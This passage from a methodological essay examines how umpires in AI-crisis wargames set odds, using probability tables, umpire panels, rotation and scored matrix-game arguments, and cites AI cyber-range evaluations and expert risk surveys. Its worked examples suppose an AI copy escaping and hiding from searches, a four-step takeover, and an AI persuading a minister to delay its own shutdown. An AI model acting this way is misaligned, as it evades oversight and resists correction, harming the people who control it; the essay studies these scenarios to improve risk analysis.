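In the second row, one panellist with an extreme view moves the geometric mean of odds by 18 points but doesn't change the median. (If she said 100%, the geometric mean would be 100% whatever the others thought, so this rule needs a cap.) The median has the opposite fault, since it would still be 30% if the two most worried panellists both said 99%. In the third row, a single change of membership raises all three results by at least 12 points. The choice of rule made less difference than that with the original panel, so whoever selects the panel has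 more influence here than whoever chooses the rule.

The organisers also have to decide whether the umpire rolls against the same combined number every turn. The panellists probably disagree about something fairly stable, such as how well cloud companies monitor the machines they rent out. If the monitoring is poor this turn, it will be poor next turn. Rolling against 36% each turn ignores this and treats the turns as independent. The umpire could instead pick one panellist's estimate at random before the run and use it throughout. With the same five estimates, the copy then lasts four turns in 6.2% of runs, up from 1.7%, and more than three-quarters of those survivals happen in runs that drew the 70% estimate.

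### Tying entries to measurements

Some entries can rest partly on tests of real AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and lets AI models attack them. In one of these, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model.

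An organiser who used the April result to set the probability of "the AI takes over a small company's network" at 30% would have had to raise it to 60% a month later, for a model with the same name. The rise could have been chance, since two equally able models given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, which no model had completed before, so the improvement was probably real.

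Entries went out of date even faster later in the year. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. An entry based on the older model would have been close to 0%, and one based on either newer model close to 100%. Any entry based on a measurement should therefore include the model's name and the date of the test.

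Games set in the future can't rely on tests alone, because nobody can yet test a model from 2028. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a method that game designers could borrow. The researchers ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one an AI can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten, and then to estimate the chance of some harm. They repeat the question for harder and easier tasks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* applied the same idea to the chance that a criminal group develops and deploys malware. A wargame table could likewise list one probability for each level of ability. When a new test result came out, the organisers would move to another level without reconvening the panel. They would still rely on the panel's opinion of how ability in a test carries over to the real world.

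Much depends on that opinion, because a model's success rate on a range doesn't show how often it would succeed against real companies. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The result also depends on how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) the model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

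The December range was more realistic, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many remaining differences from a real attack. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect. These differences mostly made the attack easier. But AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human helper could improve them. Since the results could be too high or too low, an organiser can't adjust them for a real attack by subtracting a fixed amount.

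The entry on the hidden copy has a more basic problem, which is that AISI measured whether models could break in, not whether a copy could hide. The range had no security team looking for the intruder, so it could not show how often one would catch it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the December results don't provide "evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". Twelve successes out of twelve should make the panel more confident that an AI could break into a poorly watched company, but they should barely change its 30% estimate for hiding.

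Military tables are based on better evidence. The Halsey tables draw on exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and a book of results from earlier Halsey games. AI wargamers should be careful about using earlier games as a source. If an umpire's improvised ruling in one game becomes an entry in the next game's table, people could mistake her opinion for data.

### What the table stops, and what gets past it

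The two umpires discussed earlier gave an AI takeover a 50% and a 70% chance of success at each of four steps, so takeovers happened in 6% and 24% of their games. If a table fixes the chance at 60% per step, both umpires produce takeovers in 13% of games (0.6⁴ = 0.1296). An umpire who follows the table can't steer the AI towards the ending she expects, either deliberately or without noticing. The 13% may be badly wrong, but a critic who thinks so can find the entry she disagrees with and argue about that.

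Scientists use preregistration for much the same reason. Before collecting data, a researcher files a dated plan that fixes her hypothesis and how she will test it. Without a plan, she could try several analyses and report the one that gave the result she wanted, perhaps sincerely believing it was the right one all along. A sealed table likewise stops an umpire from choosing the odds after she knows which result she prefers.

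Fixing the probabilities before play differs from preregistering a drug trial because the table of probabilities partly determines the results. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves about what the data show, and because the data come from patients, they can still prove the researchers wrong. The dice in a wargame follow the table. If the organisers write 60% for each of the four steps to a takeover, about 13% of attempts will succeed, and running a thousand games would only confirm that the dice are fair.

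Fixing the probabilities before play shifts much of the umpire's influence to whoever writes the probability table. That person chooses which events to list as well as how likely each one is. If the table lists ten kinds of disaster, each with a 5% chance, and the umpire rolls separately for each one every turn, at least one disaster will strike in about 40% of turns. A reviewer who checks the entries one at a time will find nothing wrong, because no single entry looks alarmist.

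The umpire also keeps some influence, because they must decide which entry applies and how often to roll. Suppose the entry for the hidden copy had been worded only as "a copy stays hidden", and the AI had made five copies. The table would allow the umpire to roll once, giving the AI a 30% chance of keeping a copy hidden, or to roll separately for each copy, giving it an 83% chance of keeping at least one hidden. Careful wording can remove this ambiguity, as "at least one working copy" does in the entry above, but only for cases that the table's author thought of.

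Players will always attempt actions that the table doesn't cover. One large naval game averaged 683 separate orders per move, according to Burns and colleagues, and even the Halsey programme, which has been building its tables since 2003, has no good way to work out what happens when a headquarters has too much going on at once. The same forum noted a lack of tables for how information campaigns affect public opinion. Mouat puts politics, morale, influence and cyber in a category he calls "unmeasurable". AISI's ranges have since made a small part of cyber measurable, but most of an AI crisis game still falls into the unmeasurable category. If the AI's player tries to talk a senator into blocking the search for stray copies, the table will have no entry for it. Publishing the table can make this problem look smaller than it is, because players may stick to the listed actions.

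If an action isn't in the table, the umpire can still state its probability aloud before she rolls. That stops her from adjusting the odds after seeing the dice, and it gives the players a number to object to. But she has to come up with the number in a minute or two, and it will be one person's opinion.

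## Does it help to use several umpires, or to rotate them?

An umpire who has to come up with a probability in a minute or two could ask somebody else for a second opinion. Organisers can build this into a game in four ways:

- In a discussing panel, several umpires talk a question over and agree on a ruling.
- In an averaged panel, each umpire privately writes down a probability, and the organisers roll dice against the average.
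- In an opposed pair, one umpire expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe and the other doubts it, and both give an opinion on each ruling.
- In a rotation, only one umpire rules at a time, but another takes over for the next turn or the next run.

Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements in AI wargames. The evidence comes from forecasting, intelligence analysis and military games, and from arithmetic.

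### How far apart two umpires can be

Extra umpires are worth the trouble only if umpires would rule very differently from one another. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the 25th percentile at 1%. If an organiser picked two of these researchers at random, there would be about a one in eight chance that one had answered 1% or less and the other 25% or more.

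Organisers don't usually pick umpires at random, though. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that AI ethicists are unlikely to attend such a summit. People who think the worry is misplaced are also unlikely to attend, so an organiser who looks for umpires there will mostly find worried ones.

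Long discussion does little to bring the two camps closer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers), and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end they gave 20% and 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The gap remained even though both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg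 and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side in the institute's larger 2022 tournament.

The participants in 2023 disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. An umpire has to rule on much the same questions when a copy of an AI escapes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which traces where opposing experts disagree, likewise finds that disputes about existential risk concern forecasts and causes more than values. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, differs from his opponent mainly over how the technology will develop and whether people can recover from its failures. An umpire could leave a dispute about values to the players, but she can't resolve a turn without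 taking a position on whether a failure is recoverable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 surveys show less of a divide between specialists and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, if it arrives this century. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. An organiser who wants a sceptical umpire can no longer simply hire a superforecaster. Individual experts still differ a good deal, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts.

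Some of the disagreement concerns how fast AI will improve, which the designer of a game usually settles before play. The median expert in 2026 gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. That gap is nearly as large as the one Hadshar reports between superforecasters (2.13%) and specialists (12%) for the same kind of catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. Two umpires in a game with a fixed, rapid pace may therefore disagree less than their general opinions suggest, though medians can't show how much less.

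### Averaging independent estimates

An experiment at the University of Melbourne shows roughly how much averaging scores can help. Fifteen raters each scored the same 64 analytical reports, using criteria that American intelligence officials apply to their own analysts' work. The raters were postgraduates and recent graduates in the humanities who had experience of marking essays. They trained together for two hours, then scored the reports independently.

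The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when raters agree more closely. A single rater's scores reached only 0.37, which counts as poor. Averages of three raters reached 0.61, just inside the range that counts as good, and averages of all fifteen reached 0.90, which is excellent. When the researchers dropped a single criterion, on the use of visual information, the figure for three raters rose to 0.76, only slightly below the figure for six raters using all the criteria. An organiser with three umpires may therefore gain as much from wording a question more clearly as from finding three more umpires.

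These figures measure reliability, meaning that another panel of the same kind would give about the same score. They don't measure accuracy. If all fifteen raters had been too impressed by confident prose, their average would have been just as reliable but wrong. If five umpires all give a hidden copy of an AI a 70% chance of staying hidden and the real chance is 20%, they are perfectly reliable, but every estimate is 50 percentage points too high.

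Some evidence suggests that averaging also improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that, on the short-term questions from 2022, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. It also finds no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so an organiser can't decide between a worried umpire and a sceptical one by checking whose recent predictions came true.

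Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) goes further and argues that these probabilities don't come from any validated method and can amount to guesses that look like measurements. If that's right, the average of five umpires' probabilities is more stable but still a guess. An umpire has to guess anyway, because the game must continue and ruling that "the copy is never found" is also a guess. But the objection is a good reason not to present a panel's agreement as evidence that its number is correct. It applies less to rulings on ordinary matters, such as how fast a cloud company can search its machines.

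### Umpires from one professional network

Averaging works because one umpire's mistakes partly cancel another's, and they cancel less if the umpires tend to make the same mistakes. Let s be the spread (the standard deviation) of a single umpire's errors in percentage points, and r the correlation between any two umpires' errors. If r is 0, one umpire's error gives no clue to another's. If r is 1, they always err together. The average of k estimates has a spread of

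s × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

The term (1 − r)/k comes from errors that differ between umpires, and it shrinks as the panel grows. The r that stands alone comes from errors they share, and it stays the same however many people join. If a single umpire's errors have a spread of 20 points, the formula gives these results:

| Number of umpires | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
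| 2 | 14.1 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 11.0 | 15.5 |

Five umpires with independent errors cut the spread from 20 points to about 9. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, five umpires cut it only to 16.5, and adding more can't bring it below 15.5.

Nobody has measured r for people who umpire AI games, and 0.6 is only an illustration. But Intelligence Rising's facilitators exchanged lessons for years and recruit new facilitators through their professional networks, so their errors are probably far from independent.

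A panel like this also looks more reliable than it is, because the umpires' shared errors don't show up as disagreement. The more alike the umpires think, the more reliable the panel seems. When r is 0.6, the five estimates typically have a spread of about 13 points around their own average, compared with 20 if the umpires were independent. Someone who saw only those five numbers and assumed independence would calculate that the average has a spread of less than 6 points, when the true figure is 16.5.

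Replacing one of the five umpires with an outsider can narrow the spread of the average more than adding any number of insiders would. The spread falls to 14 points if the outsider's errors are as large as the others' but independent of them. The outsider needn't be sceptical about AI, but she does need to have learned about the subject from different people.

### Letting the umpires talk

Umpires who discuss their estimates can correct a mistake that averaging would only reduce. Suppose one of five umpires used to work for a cloud company and knows that a certain search almost always finds stray programs. She gives the hidden copy a 5% chance of escaping detection, while the others guess 50%. The average is 41%. If she can explain how the search works, the others will probably move most of the way to 5%.

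In the US Naval War College's large games, experts debate each result among themselves before the players hear what has changed, according to Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication there. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, also wants experts to debate until they compromise on a plausible outcome. As Burns and colleagues summarise his view, confidence in the outcome should rise with the number of experts and with how much they know. Greater knowledge does justify more confidence, but adding experts does so only to the extent that they judge independently, and discussion makes them less independent. Once a famous researcher has said "obviously it escapes", the other experts may well give estimates close to hers.

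Compromise can also hide disagreement among the umpires. If a panel of five argues over whether an escaped copy would keep the original's goals, then settles on "probably", the players and anyone who later reads about the run will see only that ruling and won't know that two of the umpires thought the opposite.

The Delphi method, which resembles the IDEA protocol, keeps some of the benefits of both panels. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a Delphi study that MIT researchers ran in late 2025, in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 AI risks in three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. Umpires could do a much shorter version for one or two important rulings per run. Each would write a number and a sentence of explanation, read the others' answers, and then write a second number.

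Even a large and careful panel doesn't settle how likely a disaster is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the MIT panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, for instance more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together, these imply a roughly 15% chance of any such event by 2031. The questions differed (the MIT researchers also counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy), but an umpire who relied on the MIT panel would expect disasters much more often than one who relied on the Institute's experts.

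### An opposed pair

The case for an opposed pair of umpires is that people argue more carefully when someone in the room is likely to object. Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, makes a version of this argument in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*. A leader with one biased adviser will probably adopt that adviser's bias, because the adviser frames the question. A leader with several biased advisers can do better if their biases differ, they debate in front of the leader, and they return to the disputed points later. Nagle is writing mainly about advisers and players, but the same reasoning applies to umpires.

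His model includes a leader who listens and then decides, but an opposed pair of umpires has no such leader. If they can't agree, somebody still has to give the players a result. The pair could combine their estimates, but the choice of rule matters even more here than it did for the probability table. The two groups finished at 20% and 0.12% in 2023. The plain average of those figures is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The plain average also gives both umpires a reason to exaggerate, since a worried umpire could double it by saying 40% instead of 20%.

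A better use for two umpires is to find out which rulings depend on who makes them. Suppose both umpires put the chance that a search finds the copy between 30% and 40%. They can roll against 35% and move on. But if one then gives a 10% chance that the copy will resist its operators and the other gives 80%, the run's ending may depend on whose number is used. The organisers could play the next turn twice, once each way, or flip a coin to choose one umpire's number and write down the other. Nagle wants the control team to record every disagreement that debate doesn't resolve, because those points need more research.

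Organisers shouldn't expect the pair to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Learning this would help in a wargame, because a designer can do little with a disagreement about whether the AI is dangerous. If the pair instead disagree about whether the first visible accident would lead governments to act, she can vary that in the next run. Forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey disagreed on almost exactly that point. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

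Two umpires with opposing views can't correct an assumption they share. Two people who disagree about AI catastrophe may both expect AI to be extremely powerful by 2030 and differ only on whether it will be safe. The organiser also sets the limits of the debate by choosing the pair, so one who wants a gloomy game can pair a very worried umpire with a mildly sceptical one.

### Rotating by turn or by run

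Rotation stops any one umpire from making every ruling in a series of games, and changing umpires during a run may also keep early judgements from swaying later ones. Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, had 182 US Army officers judge how well simulated soldiers performed their tasks. About 16% kept to their initial verdict on more than 90% of later questions, although the soldiers did some tasks well and others badly. Another 55 officers (30%) gave overall judgements that didn't fit their own marks for the parts. An umpire who decided in the first turn that the AI was dangerous might likewise keep to that view, while one who takes over in the third turn has no earlier ruling of her own to defend.

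But the new umpire does have to accept the story so far. If her predecessor ruled that the laboratory's security was excellent, she can't easily let the AI escape in the next turn. The umpire who rules first therefore has more influence than one who rules later. Players may also have to deal with governments whose competence changes depending on who is umpiring.

Rotating umpires by turn can also lead to very different endings from rotating them by run. Suppose one umpire gives the AI a 90% chance on every ruling and the other gives it 10%.

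| How the same two umpires share the work | AI must win all four rulings | AI must win any one of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each umpires half of the runs | 33% | 67% |
| They average their estimates on every ruling | 6% | 94% |
| They alternate turns, one ruling each | 0.8% | 99% |

Each umpire judges the same way in every row of the table. Suppose the AI needs four successes to take over. If the umpires alternate turns, the sceptic rules on two of the four steps in every run and nearly always stops the AI. If each umpire judges whole runs instead, the sceptic stops the AI in her half of the runs, while the worried umpire lets it win in 66% of hers.

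For a game meant as evidence, rotating umpires by run is usually better, for the same reason that an umpire might use one panellist's estimate for a whole run. It also keeps each umpire's results separate, so anyone can compare them.

### What rotation can measure

To make that comparison fair, the organisers should draw lots to decide who umpires each run, and keep the scenario and the kind of players the same. The number of runs they need depends on how far apart the umpires' true takeover rates are. Call these rates p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each umpire needs about

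n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 30% and 60%, n is 42, so the two umpires need 84 games between them. That is fewer than for the earlier rates of 6% and 24%, because these rates are further apart, but the games would still take about 390 hours at Intelligence Rising's average game length.

A smaller rotation can easily mislead. If each of these umpires ran ten games, the one with the higher true takeover rate would have about a 12% chance of seeing no more takeovers than the other. Organisers who rotated their umpires over twenty games and found similar endings would have learned very little about whether the umpires differ. If the umpires also compared notes between games, they might become more alike, and the experiment would underestimate the difference between two umpires who had not conferred.

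A clear difference would show that the choice of umpire affects the ending, and roughly by how much, but not which umpire was closer to the truth. Organisers can learn how umpires differ with much less effort by having a second umpire rule again on recorded situations, since one run contains many rulings but only one ending.

### Costs, and conflict between experts

Five umpires would add a third or more to the number of people in a game like the AI Futures exercise, and some of them would be experts who could otherwise have played. Discussion also takes time. In the Naval War College's large games, two moves a day leave about two hours for adjudication, and sorting the orders can take up a third of the time available. If a panel in an AI game discussed each of the thirteen questions from the shutdown example for five minutes, it would need 65 minutes, more than twice the length of a round.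 A panel whose members write down numbers and average them needs perhaps a minute per question, so it is the only kind that could handle most rulings.

Experts also clash with each other, which Pellegrino calls "SME-on-SME violence" (SME stands for subject-matter expert). The term covers disputes between expert players and expert adjudicators, as well as disagreements between experts generally. When a result contradicts the players' experience, they conclude that the adjudicators don't know what they are doing. The adjudicators, who can see what the other side did, think the same about the players. Some players then stop taking the game seriously. Pellegrino adds that much of this expertise comes from peacetime. There has never been an AI takeover, so experts who disagree about one can't settle the dispute by citing precedent.

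Pellegrino wants to reduce these conflicts, and Nagle wants to use them. Both can be right, depending on the game's purpose. Stopping to argue about alignment makes a game less absorbing for officials who are there to learn what a crisis feels like, but those arguments provide useful information in a game meant to explore what might happen. In either kind of game, arguing in front of the players can reveal a secret, just as an open die roll can. The umpires can avoid this by silently writing down their estimates, rolling the dice, and arguing after the run, but by then a factual mistake that one of them could have quickly corrected is already part of the story.

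## Can scored arguments replace the umpire's opinion?

In a matrix game, the players argue about an action before the umpire rules on it. A player says what she wants to happen and gives her reasons, the others give reasons why it might fail, and the balance of reasons sets the odds for a dice roll. In principle, the umpire only has to judge how good the reasons are and no longer needs an opinion on whether an AI can escape.

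### From Engle's referee to Mouat's cards

Chris Engle invented the matrix game in the United States in 1988. According to *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory game about unrest in a fictional post-Soviet city, he wanted rules that let a player represent anything from one person to a whole country. He also wanted the rules to cover culture and beliefs, which he thought number-heavy wargames missed. The original "matrix" was a set of cue words that framed the arguments. Designers later dropped the cue words but kept the name.

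Engle's *Free Engle Matrix Games* describes a common form of matrix game in which the player states an action, its result and three reasons. A referee then decides what the player must roll, so the referee's opinion still sets the odds. Engle made this explicit in a 2011 comment on the hobby blog Hill Cantons, where he gave a rule for rolling two dice. The player needs 11 or less (a 97% chance) if the referee wants the action to happen, 9 or less (83%) if the referee is neutral, and 7 or less (58%) if the referee doesn't want it. The rule suits a storytelling game but would ruin a game meant as evidence.

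Armed forces later took up the method for politics and other matters that are hard to put into tables. *The utility of narrative matrix games* (Curry, 2020) uses it for a confrontation short of war in the Baltic Sea. Curry notes the difficulty of keeping the game on its narrative track while letting the story emerge from play. An umpire who keeps the game on track regains some power over the outcome.

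Tom Mouat, the British officer whose slides on dice came up earlier, has run matrix games since 1988. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, allows each actor one action per turn and asks for a measurable result. Once both sides have given their reasons, he lists several ways to settle the matter:

- An umpire hears the reasons and decides. This helps if the players know little about the subject, but they may stop caring if they think the umpire is writing the story.
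- The players talk until they agree on the result, or at least on its probability.
- A panel of experts decides and explains why. Mouat would use this only for technical questions, such as whether a type of hacking attack is possible.
- Each strong reason in favour adds 1 to a roll of two dice, each strong reason against subtracts 1, and the action succeeds on 7 or more.
- Everyone privately picks a card with a probability on it, and all reveal their cards at once.
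- The players vote "agree", "disagree" or "not sure", without dice.

For years Mouat mostly added and subtracted reasons himself, adjusting his view to the mood of the room. He now recommends the probability cards for policy and analytical games, because he thinks the older methods failed to use a group's main strength, which is pooling separate judgements.

### What one argument is worth

Two dice can land in 36 ways, and 21 of them total 7 or more. An action with as many reasons for it as against it, or with no reasons at all, therefore succeeds 58% of the time. Mouat calls the extra 8 points above even odds a "narrative bias", since success moves the story along.

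| Accepted reasons for, minus reasons against | Roll needed | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +3 | 4 or more | 92% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 83% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 72% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 58% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 42% |
| −2 | 9 or more | 28% |
| −3 | 10 or more | 17% |

When the reasons for and against are balanced, one more accepted reason in favour raises the chance by 14 points, and one more against lowers it by 17. Whoever decides which reasons count still has that much influence on each ruling.

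In an example from *Kazhdyy Gorod*, a police chief wants to disperse protesters in an industrial district and gives four reasons, all of which the facilitator accepts. The other players object that the factories have walls and fences, and that the area is full of pipes and concrete to throw. The facilitator doubts that the protesters would be inside a factory and thinks they could find things to throw almost anywhere, so he counts the two objections as one, which raises the chance of success from 83% to 92%. His reasoning is sensible, but another facilitator could just as sensibly have counted both objections separately.

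These decisions compound, as the umpires' percentages did in the earlier four-step takeover. If the reasons balance at every step, the AI takes over 12% of the time (0.583⁴). An umpire who finds one extra reason for the AI at every step raises that to 27%, and one who finds one extra reason against it lowers it to 3%, a ninefold difference.

Some of the standing rules also affect the odds, though players may assume they are neutral. Mouat gives a bonus to arguments that build on earlier successes. If that bonus is +1, the same four-step takeover succeeds 22% of the time instead of 12%, because each success makes the next one easier. This is a reasonable way to get a coherent story, but it makes long chains of both disasters and successful diplomacy more likely. In *ISIS Crisis*, a game about Iraq and Syria, the designers put a standing penalty of 1 on anything that needs a decision by the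 Iraqi government, to represent incompetence, until somebody successfully argues for reform. An AI game with the same penalty on regulators would lower their chance of success on an evenly argued action from 58% to 42%.

### Letting the players set the number

With probability cards, the umpire doesn't have to weigh the reasons. Mouat wants everyone present, including people without a role in the game, to choose a card without discussion. Somebody still has to combine the cards, and Mouat suggests using the most common card or the median, since they are quicker to find than the mean.

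If the most common card sets the odds, one person's choice can change them a lot. Suppose seven people judge whether a hidden copy of an AI survives a search, and their cards read 10, 30, 30, 50, 70, 70 and 70%. The most common card is 70%, the median is 50% and the mean is 47%. If one person who chose 70% had chosen 30% instead, the most common card and the median would both fall to 30%, and the mean would fall to 41%. That one change would move the official odds by 40 points, more than twice what one argument is worth on two dice. The median is safer, although it still moves by 20 points here. As with a panel's estimates, the organisers should set the rule in advance.

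Players also have a stake in the result. The player who runs the laboratory wants the search to succeed and may choose her card to help it. Mouat calls this "voting for yourself" and suggests barring players from voting on their own arguments and watching how their direct rivals vote. This can leave few voters in a small game, which is another reason to bring in people who aren't playing.

In Engle's more recent design, described in *What are social matrix games*, nobody estimates how likely a move is to work. Any player may challenge a move, and the move must survive a 50/50 roll for each challenge, so a move that three players challenge survives 12.5% of the time. The umpire no longer sets the odds, but they now depend on how many players dislike the move, and players can dislike a move that is quite likely to work.

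### A rubric for deciding which reasons count

If the umpire does weigh the reasons, a written rubric can narrow her choices. Hobbyists have tried simple versions. balagan.info's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* proposes that each argument include a change, a specific benefit, and support from what the game has already established. *Matrix Game Chess* describes a hypothetical referee who uses a table to rate arguments about chess moves, with legal moves rated very strong. That works because the referee can check the moves against the rules of chess.

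For an AI game, one possible rubric, so far untested, would count a reason as one point only if it passes four tests:

1. **Mechanism.** The player says how the reason makes the result likelier.
2. **Evidence.** The reason rests on something outside the game that others can look up, on the briefing, or on an earlier event in the run.
3. **Resources.** The actor has the access, money and time that the reason requires.
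4. **No double counting.** The reason would still matter if the other accepted reasons were false.

Suppose a government is about to shut down an AI system, and the AI's player says, "The AI persuades the technology minister to delay the shutdown by two weeks." If somebody is playing the minister, Mouat advises skipping the dice and letting the two players talk. The umpire then has nothing to decide, but the AI is only as persuasive as the person playing it, so the game may misrepresent a system that can out-argue most people.

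Suppose nobody is playing the minister. Earlier turns established that her ministry uses the AI to pay benefits and draft briefings, and that security advisers have warned her about it.

| Reason | Ruling | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For: the AI is more persuasive than any human | Asserts an ability without a mechanism | 0 |
| For: it drafts her briefings and can tailor them to her | Has a mechanism and access; the player cites an experiment on AI persuasion | +1 |
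| For: a shutdown would delay benefit payments | Follows from an earlier turn | +1 |
| For: she faces an election next month | Matters here only because of the late payments | 0 |
| Against: security advisers have warned her | Happened in an earlier turn | −1 |
| Against: only the cabinet can delay a shutdown | Contradicts the briefing, which lets her decide alone | 0 |
| Against: nobody would trust a machine pleading for its life | Has no evidence, and the briefings needn't plead | 0 |

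The total is +1, which gives a 72% chance of success. Without the rubric, an umpire who expects the AI to succeed might accept all four reasons in favour and only one objection, the advisers' warning, for a total of +3 and a 92% chance. A sceptic might accept all three objections and only one reason in favour, the late payments, for a total of −2 and a 28% chance. The rubric gives both umpires grounds to drop their weakest reasons.

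They may still disagree about the experiment on AI persuasion. If its subjects were ordinary volunteers, the sceptic can object that the results may not apply to a minister whose advisers have warned her. Without that point, the chance is 58%. The rubric has narrowed the gap from 64 percentage points to 14, at least in this invented case, and the remaining disagreement is about what the AI can do. The answers to ordinary questions, such as who may sign the order, were in the briefing.

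The test of evidence favours arguments that the future will resemble the past, though. A strict umpire would accept "No AI has ever talked a minister out of a decision", because others can check the record, but reject "this AI is unlike any earlier one". She could instead rule that a missing precedent counts for neither side. But if every reason depends on abilities that nobody has measured, she will have to reject them all under the rubric, which leaves a 58% chance of success that nobody in the room has argued for. Mouat lowers this to 50% by using one red die and one green, and letting a total of 7 succeed only half the time, depending on which die is higher. That 50% has no better foundation. For such questions it makes more sense to use a probability fixed before play, or the players' cards.

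Checking seven reasons against four tests also takes 28 small decisions, which slows down a format whose main attraction is speed. Mouat warns organisers against adding rules to the matrix game, and Sepinsky (2021), in *Is It a Wargame?*, rejects the idea that more detail is the key to a better wargame. The rubric is probably worth the time for the few rulings that the ending depends on, but not for minor ones such as whether a press conference goes well.

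### Eloquence, rank and shared assumptions

People who speak well have an advantage in any game that runs on arguments. Mouat acknowledges that matrix games require players to be good with language, which can disadvantage some players in a multinational group. Rank also matters. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* lists "Senior Officer Present" as a method of adjudication, alongside combat tables and voting. In an AI game, the equivalent is a famous researcher whom other players don't want to contradict.

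As remedies, Mouat interrupts people who interrupt, gives each side one turn to speak, as in a court, and has the most senior people vote last when votes are by show of hands. Secret, simultaneous voting cards are better because nobody can copy a senior player's vote, but they don't remove the influence of the discussion. If an eloquent player has already convinced the room that the minister would give in, everyone could still write down 90%.

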